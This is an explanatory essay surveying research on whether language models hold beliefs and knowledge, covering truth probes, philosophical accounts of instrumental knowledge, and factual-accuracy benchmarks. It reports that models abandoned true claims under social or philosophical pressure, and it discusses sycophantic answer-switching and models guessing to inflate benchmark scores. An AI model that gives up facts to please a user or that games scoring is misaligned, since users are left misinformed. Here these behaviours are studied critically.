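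The experiment doesn't settle whether the assistant believes that the garden is in Okayama, because the models judged each case from a description they were given, not from a fact stored in their weights. A model could also be wrong about every patient and still show high concordance, by answering all 16 questions in line with the same mistaken z.

### Can an argument talk a model out of 2 + 2 = 4?

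People also expect some beliefs to survive pressure, which Smolin and Wilder did not put on the models. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models have beliefs that survive it. They call a belief core if many other beliefs depend on it, so that giving it up would force changes almost everywhere. Someone who rejected 2 + 2 = 4, for example, could no longer count or measure. Sokol et al. expected a model with core beliefs to protect them even when it couldn't answer an objection.

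They chose five falsehoods that models reject: that the Earth is flat, the Moon landing was fake, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, evolution is false, and 2 + 2 = 5. They then tried to talk eight models from October 2025 out of their answers, and repeated the experiment with eight newer models in February 2026. They ran each conversation five times. None of the challenges included evidence about the Earth or the Moon. Some appealed to friendship and trust. Others raised philosophical doubts, such as the argument that a model only repeats patterns in its training data and so has no right to be certain of anything. The rest used the model's earlier concessions against it or criticised how it was arguing.

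Every model gave way on every proposition in at least one run. The older ones typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were often enough. After a request to be "vulnerable", DeepSeek Reasoner agreed that the Earth is flat. Some of the newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted such appeals but yielded to the philosophical arguments. They first granted that their confidence only reflected their training, then withdrew the particular claim.

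These results are weaker than they sound. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as failing if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement in even one of five runs. They don't report how often models failed, so we can't distinguish a model that failed once from one that failed every time. They also didn't test people with the same conversations. Students reading Descartes for the first time sometimes say they can't be sure they have hands, but they go on using them as before. To tell whether a model's change of answer was equally shallow, we would have to see what it did next. If it agreed that 2 + 2 = 5 and then added up a restaurant bill correctly, the agreement was probably only verbal.

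Sokol and colleagues conclude only that these propositions did not work as core beliefs under these conditions. That is compatible with the high concordance in the other experiment. A person may have a consistent view of whether a patient is ill and abandon it as soon as a confident colleague disagrees. The models may likewise have coherent beliefs that they don't defend well, and the improvement between October and February suggests that how well they defend them can change quickly. It is less clear that training a model to resist familiar challenges gives it a core belief. For that, Sokol and colleagues would want the model to also resist new kinds of pressure and defend claims it was not trained to defend.

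### What happens inside when the prompt says New York

A model's answer under pressure might differ from what guides it internally. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal activity of models that had to choose between two answers. A typical prompt included the claim that the capital of France is New York, followed by a question about what the capital is. The model reasoned in writing before giving its final answer.

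To find out which city was active inside the network, they copied its internal state at some point in the reasoning into a separate run of the same model, where it replaced the "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model went on to describe Paris, they counted the state as being about Paris. They did this at many points in the reasoning and in many layers, the successive stages of the network's computation. They call the share of states that produced "Paris" the belief dominance of Paris. They then subtracted the false answer's score from the true answer's, so a positive result favours the true answer.

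The median differences for 300 questions about facts show how the wording of the prompt affected two models, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the prompt added to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention ("New York is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, credited to Encyclopaedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |

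A false claim had much more effect than a neutral mention, and the effect was even larger when the claim came from a better source. Testimony affects people in roughly the same way, although Gemma was remarkably easy to sway.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also strengthened the internal state for the answer the model had not chosen. This shifted the model's preference towards that answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and the task, compared with 50% by chance. The internal states therefore helped to cause the answers, as representationalists expect beliefs to do. In another test, the models were given labelled examples and had to classify their own score for an answer as low, medium or high. They were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so they may have some limited access to their own states.

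It is more doubtful whether these states should be called beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in response to the prompt, which need not be what the model holds true. Someone who has just finished a novel set in Kyoto may have Kyoto on their mind while knowing that the garden is in Okayama. The neutral mention had only a small effect, so the measure isn't only picking up which city the prompt brought to mind. But representing Paris is still different from representing it as true that Paris is the capital of France.

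### Looking for truth inside the network

Other researchers have used probes to look for truth directly in a network's internal state. A probe is a small separate program that takes the numbers in that state and predicts something about the text being processed. Researchers give the network many statements that they know to be true or false, record its internal states, and fit the probe to tell the two groups apart. If a weighted sum of the numbers can separate them, researchers call the corresponding direction in the space of internal states a "truth direction".

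A successful probe may have detected something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose four standards for calling an internal representation a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy.** The representation should be mostly right where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Otherwise it can't help explain why the model does so well. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that met this standard on their own data, which contained no negative statements. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth only in affirmative sentences.

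A representation that tracks truth should be coherent. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the denial as false, and rewording a statement shouldn't change how it is marked. Researchers can test this without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent believer who thinks the number is probably even must also think it is probably not odd. Coherence is not enough to show that a representation tracks truth, because it might instead track what most Westerners believe, which may be nearly as coherent. This is a particular worry for a network that learned from what people wrote. To separate the two, researchers need statements that are true but widely disbelieved, and the truth of such statements is often disputed.

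**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading the representation should work for different subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that it partly does. A probe fitted to any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics) worked well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, on cases in which a model had given one answer and then switched to another that a supposed expert preferred. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts and much less so when the model has to compute intermediate results.

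Ying and colleagues call the switched answers sycophantic lies, assuming that the model believed its first answer. It may instead have changed its mind, which may be sensible when someone with a doctorate in mathematics disagrees about a mathematical question. In that case, there was no lie for an accurate truth probe to detect. However, a probe fitted to all the kinds of data together also worked well on the switched answers. Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists alongside more specialised ones, and that a probe fitted to a single subject may miss it.

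**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation to produce its output. When Ying and colleagues shifted a model's internal states along the general direction, its answers became slightly worse, but shifting them along a specialised direction increased its confidence in the correct answers. The general direction might therefore be a by-product that an outside observer can read but the network doesn't use.

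No representation in this research clearly meets all four standards. The specialised directions do better on use and the general direction does better on uniformity, but a belief should meet both standards. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which probes trained on one task worked on similar tasks but failed on different ones. That study concluded that models have several distinct notions of truthfulness.

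Cappelen and Dever wouldn't be troubled if the search failed. They think finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state. For example, someone can follow the rules of English grammar even if no part of their brain applies those rules while they talk. And if part of a network responds most strongly to pictures that look to us like a dog's snout, that response alone doesn't make its activity about snouts.

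Herrmann and Levinstein had a practical reason to look for beliefs inside models. Economists often find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model cannot collect winnings and may not want them. Smolin and Wilder offered models imaginary bets anyway, and the strongest models responded consistently. Behaviour is a better guide to models' degrees of belief than one might have expected in 2024. The evidence from behaviour is currently stronger than the evidence from probes, so the case for belief is stronger on an interpretationist view than on a representationalist one.

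### Whose belief would it be?

If there is a belief about Jamie, a suspected werewolf, it might belong to the network, which is the same in every conversation, or only to the conversation in which the model considered Jamie's behaviour. Smolin and Wilder found a way to measure the difference. For each of 30 cases of each kind, they had a model write five separate pieces of reasoning, then ran five independent continuations of each piece, every one giving a numerical probability. That made 750 answers per model for each kind of case. They tested two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

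If the belief belonged entirely to the network, the 25 answers about Jamie would vary in the same way whichever piece of reasoning they continued from. If each piece of reasoning settled the answer, the five answers that followed it would agree, and answers would differ only between pieces of reasoning. The result was about halfway between these, with roughly half of the variation in the answers about a case coming from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

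In another test, answers from one line of reasoning predicted decisions that followed a different one with some success, but evidence from the same line of reasoning usually predicted them better. So conversations with the same network begin from similar starting points, and the reasoning in each one then partly determines the decision. Similarly, two doctors who trained together may agree about most patients but differ about one because they noticed different things in the notes.

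This supports the suggestion that what counts as the believer depends on what is believed. A suspicion about Jamie forms during a conversation. Conversations would presumably differ much less about a fact learned in training, such as where the garden is, but Smolin and Wilder didn't test such facts.

They didn't vary the persona either. Ying and colleagues came close when they asked models to pretend to be a dishonest person. Their ordinary truth probes scored little better than chance on the statements that followed. The test counted false statements as the expected answers, so probes that still tracked the truth would have scored well below chance. The role therefore changed whatever the probes were measuring. The network may represent the character's own view of things, or probes fitted to ordinary statements may not work on role-play.

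### Bets that nobody pays

Sokol and colleagues use "belief" and "commitment" interchangeably, which would be a mistake if commitment meant taking responsibility for a claim. A model could always answer that 2 + 2 = 4 without taking responsibility for the answer, just as a pocket calculator does. And a clinic that used a model to screen patients could take full responsibility for its recommendations whether or not the model believed them.

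The imaginary bets show the difference. Suppose a model's z for a patient is 0.20, and it recommends a bet that wins nine points if she has kidney disease and loses one point if she doesn't. The bet is good by the model's own estimate, and the rest of its answers may be fully consistent with that estimate. But if she doesn't have the disease, the model doesn't actually lose a point. And if the model estimates her risk at 2%, advises against screening her, and she later falls ill, she can't get an explanation from z.

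## Can a system know things without being an agent?

A sceptic can accept that a model's bets are consistent, deny that it has beliefs, and conclude that it knows nothing. But there may be a kind of knowledge that requires less than ordinary belief does. The psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul proposed one in *From task structures to world models* (2024). They call it "instrumental knowledge" and contrast it with the "worldly knowledge" that people ordinarily have.

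### Balancing a ball on a box

Most people can tell, without trying either, that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball. Yildirim and Paul think people do this with a world model, an internal representation of how some part of the world works, including what causes what. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, a blog post, describes world models as compressed and "simulatable". For example, you can imagine putting the box on the ball and the ball rolling. By Yildirim and Paul's definition, you have worldly knowledge of the answer only if you use a world model to grasp what the answer is about.

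Instrumental knowledge doesn't require a world model. In a preprint, Yildirim and Paul (2023) defined it as knowledge of true propositions that a system has because of its abilities, such as the ability to give good answers to a wide range of questions. In the published version, they define it as knowledge gained by using next-word generation as an instrument. An instrument normally has a user, so the new definition, unlike the old one, raises the question of who or what that user is.

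Yildirim and Paul suggest that a model's abilities come from recognising what task a text sets. If "TL;DR" (short for "too long; didn't read") follows a long post, the next words are usually a summary, and a network that has learned this will predict them better. They think a system could even translate well by learning how words and phrases in one language correspond to those in another, with very little knowledge of the physical world.

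Learning to predict text might also give a network some knowledge of the world. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on over a million randomly generated games of Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. The model received only lists of moves, yet the researchers could read the state of the whole board from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions shifted to moves legal in the new position.

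Yildirim and Paul take this to show that prediction can produce a world model, but they warn that most of life is harder to represent than a board of 64 squares. They also cite a study that compared how similar pairs of colours were inside ordinary language models with how similar they look to people. The correlation was only about 0.2, though the models were much weaker than today's.

They expect a model to acquire only as much worldly knowledge as its usual tasks make worthwhile. A rough simulation is enough to predict whether a liquid will flow left or right, but predicting its exact path takes a detailed one. If the training text rarely depends on the exact path, training will do little to make the network represent it.

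### The television remote

Paul developed the proposal further in *Knowledge in Animals and Machines* (2026). On her account, knowing something is roughly having information and using it to guide action, which both animals and people can do. She illustrates the idea of an instrument with a television remote, which you can use to change the channel without understanding the signal it sends. For a language model, the instrument is next-word prediction, and Paul assumes the model uses it without having a world model.

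The result is a modified version of the traditional analysis of knowledge. A model instrumentally knows that the Koraku-en Garden is in Okayama if:

1. The garden is in Okayama.
2. The model has an "instrumental belief" that it is, meaning that it has this information by way of next-word prediction and uses it to guide what it does.
3. The belief is justified, because it comes from "proper use" of the instrument, and such use is reliable in that context.

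The third condition is a form of reliabilism that judges a system's reliability only under proper use. A remote isn't unreliable because it fails to change the channel when pointed at the wall. Asking a model a clear factual question is presumably proper use, while telling it to play a lost tourist and then relying on its directions is not.

Paul wants the account to exclude a thermostat, even though a thermostat appears to use information to guide action when it registers that the room is at 17 degrees and turns on the heating. A thermostat has one fixed response to one measurement, whereas a language model has to work out the task from the prompt and can use the same information in many tasks. Having linked the garden to Okayama, it can suggest a train, answer in French, or correct a user who thinks the garden is in Kyoto. The difference is partly one of degree, because engineers could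 build a thermostat that also opened windows and sent warnings.

An interpretationist could credit the model with knowledge more quickly, because doing so explains its behaviour. Paul rejects full interpretationism as too coarse. Suppose two systems give the same answers about balancing, but one simulates the objects and the other relies on how people write about them. An interpretationist who has only these answers will attribute the same beliefs to both, whereas Paul can say that one has worldly knowledge and the other only instrumental knowledge. The interpretationist can reply that a longer conversation would distinguish the two, because they will behave differently when someone asks about an object nobody has written about. That seems right, but until someone asks such a question, Paul's distinction marks a difference that the answers don't reveal.

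### The map and the way home

Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject attempts to attribute knowledge to language models. "The map does not know the way home," they write, and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. People need knowledge to make and use these tools, but the tools have none, and they have no "destinations to reach or debts to pay". Goddu and colleagues think language models are tools in the same sense. In their view, we use models to perform our tasks, but the models have no tasks of their own and, strictly speaking, don't do anything at all.

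Their other main objection is that prediction is not causal understanding. Someone who watches lights on a wall go green, yellow, red, over and over can predict that green comes after red without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the sequence, or what would change it. Goddu and colleagues argue that no amount of prediction leads to a grasp of what it is to make something happen. People develop this grasp from experience of their own and others' goal-directed actions. Goddu and colleagues also object to the name "instrumental", which psychologists use for what an animal learns about the results of its own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food.

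Paul's later account largely avoids the objection about causes, because instrumental knowledge doesn't require a world model. The example of the lights even supports her account, since someone who has watched the wall for an hour knows that green comes next, though they may have no idea why.

The objection about tools is harder to answer. A viewer uses the remote, and a hiker uses the map. On Paul's account, the model uses next-word prediction, but Goddu and colleagues could say that people use the model and that prediction is how it works. We don't say that a watch uses its spring to find out the time. A defender of Paul could point out that people use their memories to answer questions, so an instrument need not be separate from its user. But a person can also choose to check a map instead of relying on memory. An assistant that sometimes answers from its weights and sometimes searches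 the web makes a similar choice, which gives "use" a clearer meaning than it has for a watch.

### How much of an agent is left?

Paul's definition mentions guiding action, so it seems to require something that acts. Paul needs a notion of action that is broader than pursuing one's own purposes but narrower than printing a word. If printing a word were enough, Popper's imaginary computer would act when it prints logarithm tables. But if acting required pursuing one's own purposes, an assistant that tells a user where the garden is would not be acting, and its information would guide no action.

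The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Stephen Hetherington defend a similar account of knowledge that avoids this difficulty. They hold that knowing that p is a kind of know-how, which involves being able to represent the fact that p, base the representation on that fact, and use the representation to guide action when needed. They have in mind organisms whose nervous systems control them, so it is clear what is acting.

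Paul's instrumental knower is still an agent, but in a weaker sense. A full agent acts on its own beliefs and goals. An instrumental knower has a weaker kind of belief, and other people can supply its goals, but it still has to use information to do something.

Assistants that carry out long tasks with tools fit this description better than those that only answer questions. Asked to arrange a day at the garden, such an assistant might look up trains to Okayama, find that the best one is full, book a later one and move the lunch reservation. The garden's location guides many of these steps, and most of them are not sentences for the user to read. An assistant that writes software can change a line of code, run the program and check whether the error has gone. This gives it evidence about the results of its own actions, which is close to what Goddu and colleagues mean by instrumental knowledge.

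They could still reply that the trip is the user's and that the assistant doesn't care whether anyone sees the garden. Even if that is true, it isn't clear why it should prevent the assistant from knowing where the garden is. A severely depressed person may want nothing and still know where the garden is. Goddu and colleagues might answer that this person first learned about places by wanting things and going after them. But that describes how people come to know things, and they would need a further argument to show that there is no other way.

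*The Polite Liar* (2025) assesses an output as a knowledge claim without assuming a knower. It asks whether the system had evidence to support the claim. If an assistant with no access to tracking data tells a customer that a package will arrive on Tuesday, the claim is unjustified whether or not the assistant believes anything. This test works well for a single answer but is less useful for predicting whether an assistant will still be using the right address at the twentieth step of a long task.

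### Two prompts, opposite answers

Yildirim and Paul put the balancing question to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, ten times in each of two wordings. Asked about a ball and a box, it answered all ten times that balancing the ball on the box was easier. Asked about a sphere and a cube, it answered eight of the ten times that balancing the cube on the sphere was easier. But a ball is a sphere, and a box with equal sides is a cube. So if a model instrumentally believes whatever it says, GPT-4 believed two things that can hardly both be true.

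Under the truth condition, GPT-4 could not know both answers. But Paul's account might still credit it with knowing that the ball on the box is easier while it also believed the opposite. If a student gave both answers in an exam, we would doubt that she knew the right one, unless she had never learned the word "sphere".

One solution is to judge reliability within a context. GPT-4 was right ten times out of ten when the question was about a ball and a box, but at most twice when it was about a sphere and a cube. If each wording is its own context, GPT-4's belief was justified only in the first, so it knew the answer only when asked about a ball and a box.

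But the verdict depends on how broadly we define the context. If it includes both wordings, GPT-4 was right in at most 12 of 20 answers, little better than a coin toss, and even its correct answers look unjustified. If the context is a single prompt, then a true answer that the model always gives to that prompt is perfectly reliable, and the third condition adds nothing to the first. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism, because how reliable a process is depends on how broadly one describes it.

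The problem is worse for language models, because their answers can depend on differences in wording that mean nothing to the person asking. A context should therefore include at least the ordinary ways of asking the same question, since users don't know which wording will work. By that standard, GPT-4 didn't know the answer. Long tasks are another reason to define contexts broadly. If an assistant buys tickets to Okayama and then books lunch in Kyoto, it doesn't help the user that each step was reliable in its own context.

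Paul could instead deny that GPT-4 had both beliefs. Yildirim and Paul suggest that it may have treated the task as comparing how plausible the two phrases were, an approach that would work less well for rarer phrases like "a sphere on a cube". In that case, the answers don't conflict, because neither was really about balancing. But then the correct answer didn't express a belief about balancing either, and it seems wrong to call it knowledge.

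Models can also mistake the task in other ways. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) examines cases in which a user states a false belief and the model fails to confirm that the user holds it. The model may instead be judging whether the claim is true. The researchers suppressed some of one model's attention (the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier words) while it answered. This partly restored its accuracy at confirming beliefs but didn't make it better at checking the same claims, which is some evidence that the model could do the task but had confused it with another.

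A stricter test of instrumental belief would use follow-up questions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) asks a model a question whose answer should depend on whether it believes its earlier claim. A grader then decides whether the reply fits the claim, contradicts it, hedges or makes no sense. If an assistant playing a lost tourist says the garden is in Kyoto but recommends a train to Okayama to get there, we have reason to think it never believed the first answer.

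A thorough role-player would also pass this test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that telling Google's Gemini it was Qwen, a different model, appeared to genuinely change its belief about which model it was. Opposite answers are less of a problem here because one prompt contained false testimony and the other didn't. People also change their answers when someone they trust misinforms them. With the sphere and the cube, GPT-4 had no new information to explain the change.

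Smolin and Wilder found that incompatible answers are much rarer in the most capable models, so GPT-4's mistake may be weak evidence about current ones. But Paul still needs to specify how many such conflicts a knower can have, and over what range of questions.

### Five definitions and a platypus

Of the five definitions of knowledge that Fierro and colleagues adapted to language models, the simplest, Crispin Sartwell's, excludes such conflicts completely. Let M be a model and p a claim. M believes p if it gives p high confidence compared with the alternatives to p. Then:

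M knows p ⇔ p is true and M believes⁺ p

The plus sign marks a stricter kind of belief. M believes⁺ p if and only if:

1. M believes p.
2. For every claim q that follows from p, M believes q.
3. There is no claim q such that M believes q and q implies that p is false.

The second requirement is the closure condition. A model that believes⁺ that the garden is in Okayama must also believe that it is in Okayama or Kyoto, that it isn't outside Okayama, and so on without end. The third requirement rules out GPT-4's pair of answers, if we grant that balls are spheres and boxes are cubes.

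Fierro and colleagues tested the definition on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, using the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. But it also answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do, which implies that platypuses are not mammals. By this definition, the model didn't know that platypuses are mammals.

That verdict is harsh, because many people who know what a platypus is would still say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that mammals generally don't. Also, no one can fully meet the closure condition. To meet it, a mathematician who believes the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe everything that follows from them, including theorems nobody has thought of yet.

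A less strict definition, based on the philosopher J. L. Austin's work, requires only that the model probably gets the relevant consequences right. Fierro and colleagues suggest 95% as a possible threshold. They conclude that, by this definition, Llama 3 did know that platypuses are mammals, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is right most of the time. Paul's account is closest to this one. Both limit how much else a knower has to get right, and both need a principled way to set that limit.

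Llama 3 also passed Fierro and colleagues' version of the traditional definition, justified true belief. Asked to explain step by step, it gave sound reasons, such as that platypuses produce milk. The two remaining definitions are harder to apply. Linda Zagzebski requires that a belief come from intellectual virtue, which Fierro and colleagues take to mean that only truthfulness motivated the model's belief. Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as basic rather than as belief plus something else. Fierro and colleagues take this to require that a model's "knowledge bank" include the claim, but they knew of no research that had found such a component in a network.

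About half of the 105 respondents to their survey were philosophers, and 36% were computer scientists. The questions described an imaginary discovery that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. Respondents rated informal versions of the five definitions from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, ratings of 1 and 2 count as disagreement, and 4 and 5 count as agreement.

| Knowledge is… | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
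|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Basic (Williamson) | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Belief from intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that leads to correct predictions (Austin) | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Among the philosophers, 11% said that language models have knowledge now and 54% said that they don't. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. More people thought that models could have knowledge in theory, including 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things, though some may have been thinking of animals.

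The respondents were volunteers, recruited mainly through mailing lists, and they answered in 2024 or earlier, so their views about actual models may be out of date. The survey also left out the closure condition to save space, so the philosophers who rejected "true belief" were not rejecting the strict definition that Llama 3 failed. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in the Austin statement misled some people into thinking all knowledge has to serve a practical goal.

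Intellectual virtue was the only definition of knowledge that a majority of both groups accepted, and it is one of the hardest to test on a model. It is easy to check whether an answer about platypuses is correct, but Fierro and colleagues regard how to tell whether it came from intellectual virtue as an open question.

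## What do tests of a model's knowledge measure?

Researchers test what language models know even though philosophers don't agree on what knowledge is, but every test depends on some assumption about what it measures. Checking whether a model's answers are correct doesn't require assuming that the model believes them, just as one could mark an encyclopedia's entries right or wrong without supposing that it believes them. A test for lying, however, makes sense only if the model has beliefs that it could contradict.

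### Right or wrong

In early tests, models filled in blanks. According to Fierro and colleagues, Petroni and colleagues (2019) turned facts from a database into sentences such as "The capital of Germany is __". They credited a model with knowing a fact if it filled the blank correctly for even one wording. But a model that put "Berlin" here might put "Hamburg" in "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __".

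This approach treats the model like a reference book. Broersen (2025) defends a similar view in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*. We say that texts contain knowledge although they don't believe or hesitate, and Broersen thinks that for practical purposes we can talk about chatbots the same way.

Newer benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, ask whole questions. One from Google has a part that models must answer from their weights and another in which they can search the web. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores for three models, all of which now have successors:

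| Model | From its weights | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two columns come from separate parts of the benchmark, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to how much searching helps. The three models rank in the same order in both columns, but their scores are much closer with search. Claude was 46 points behind Gemini without search and 11 behind with it. When a system searches, web pages supply part of the answer, so the score reflects the whole system, including search, and not just what the network learned in training.

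Claude's 30.6% also doesn't show how many of the other 69.4% of answers were wrong and how many were statements that it didn't know. A user would want to know the difference, but a percentage of correct answers counts both the same way.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that giving zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know" encourages models to make things up, because a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

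"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Kalai (not Gil Kalai, who wrote about the Hirsch conjecture), and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the instructions, and score answers as follows:

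- a right answer scores 1
- "I don't know" scores 0
- a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t)

If a model has probability p of being right, its average score for answering is p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is zero when p equals t and positive only when p is higher. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should say that it doesn't know. With t = 0, there is no penalty, so a model can always expect to gain points by guessing, as it can on most benchmarks now.

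The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone about to buy a train ticket to the Koraku-en Garden needs more certainty than someone doing a crossword. Kalai and colleagues accept that no benchmark can reflect how serious mistakes are for every user, but they think stating a threshold matters more than which threshold is chosen. They also want to change the main benchmarks rather than add special tests for hallucination, because a developer whose model admits ignorance would do well on the special test but score worse on all the others.

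The rule helps only if a model's confidence matches how often it is right. This match is called calibration, and Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time, and the same holds for other percentages. Calibration doesn't require knowing much. A forecaster who gave the yearly average every day would be calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Calibration doesn't require beliefs either, since a weather program with no beliefs can be calibrated.

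A calibrated model can even be wrong nearly all the time. A model that has learned that people have birthdays, but has no information about one person's, should spread its probability evenly over the year. If it then picks a date at random, as models do when they produce text, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pre-trained will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

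They don't think this makes hallucination inevitable. A program with a database of answers could say "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training can teach a model to admit ignorance, though a developer who wants high scores on today's benchmarks has a reason not to. Post-training can also damage calibration. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it.

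### Asking a hundred times

A single answer, right or wrong, doesn't show what the model would say if someone asked again. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, therefore collected 100 answers to each question, using 20 different wordings. They then sorted the model's knowledge of the question into one of five statuses, according to which answers were most common and whether these included the right one. The table applies their scheme to the question of where the Koraku-en Garden is, with invented numbers:

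| Status | Definition | Example (out of 100 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent correct | One answer leads, and it is right | Okayama 90, Tokyo 6, Kyoto 4 |
| Conflicting correct | Some answers share the lead, including the right one | Okayama 46, Tokyo 46, Kyoto 8 |
| Absent | No answer stands out | Okayama 34, Tokyo 33, Kyoto 33 |
| Conflicting wrong | Some answers share the lead, all of them wrong | Tokyo 47, Kyoto 45, Okayama 8 |
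| Consistent wrong | One answer leads, and it is wrong | Tokyo 88, Okayama 7, Kyoto 5 |

Small differences can arise by chance, so Xiao and colleagues use statistical tests in four steps:

1. If clearly more than half of the responses are refusals or fall outside the options, the model's knowledge is absent.
2. If the remaining answers look like random guesses among the options, it is also absent.
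3. Otherwise, they test which two options stand above the third.
4. If one of those two is clearly ahead of the other, the knowledge is consistent. If not, it is conflicting.

A common alternative is to measure how spread out the answers are, using entropy. But a split of 45, 45 and 10 percent has almost the same entropy as a split of 60, 20 and 20 percent, about 1.37 bits. KScope distinguishes the first case, where two answers tie for most common, from the second, where one answer leads.

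However, a model can count as "consistent" even if it often gives wrong answers. A model that answered "Okayama" 60 times out of 100 and divided the rest equally between Tokyo and Kyoto would count as consistent and correct, although it named the wrong city 40 times. The result can also depend on the number of answers. With 100 answers, a split of 55 to 45 between two cities is too close to show which one the model favors, but with 1,000 answers, a split of 550 to 450 is enough.

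Xiao and colleagues applied the method to nine models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on two medical and two general question sets. Consistent knowledge, whether right or wrong, was more common than conflicting knowledge. Within each model family, larger models were consistently correct more often. Giving the models a passage that contained the answer also made them consistently correct more often on every question set.

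Consistently wrong answers seemed to need different help from the others. A shorter, more focused version of the passage helped with the other four statuses but not with this one, where naming a credible source helped more. People respond similarly to a claim that contradicts something they are sure of, so an interpretationist might count this as evidence of belief. But a misprinted atlas is also consistently wrong, so the label alone doesn't show whether the model believes what it says.

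KScope partly solves the problem shown by GPT-4's opposite answers about a ball on a box and a sphere on a cube, because a model can't reach the top status by answering correctly under just one wording. But KScope doesn't check whether the model accepts what follows from its answer. Xiao and colleagues also tested only questions with three options, and picking "Okayama" from a list is easier than coming up with it.

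### Knowledge that never comes out

In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues looked for facts that a model can recognise but not produce. They used roughly 1,700 questions about who married whom, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which record label a musician was on. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from a model and added the correct one if it wasn't among them. Another language model marked the answers.

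They then compared several ways of scoring the answers. For each one, they calculated:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

Gekhman and colleagues measured external knowledge with scores that used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it would produce a given answer, or that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. To measure internal knowledge, they trained a probe on other questions to judge from the model's internal state whether an answer was right.

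One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. Google's Gemma 2 9B produced "BMW" with a probability of 76% and "Volvo" with a probability of about 1%. The candidates were two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model's probability of producing each answer ranked the right one higher in three pairs (K = 0.375). Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

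Across the three models in the study, K was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

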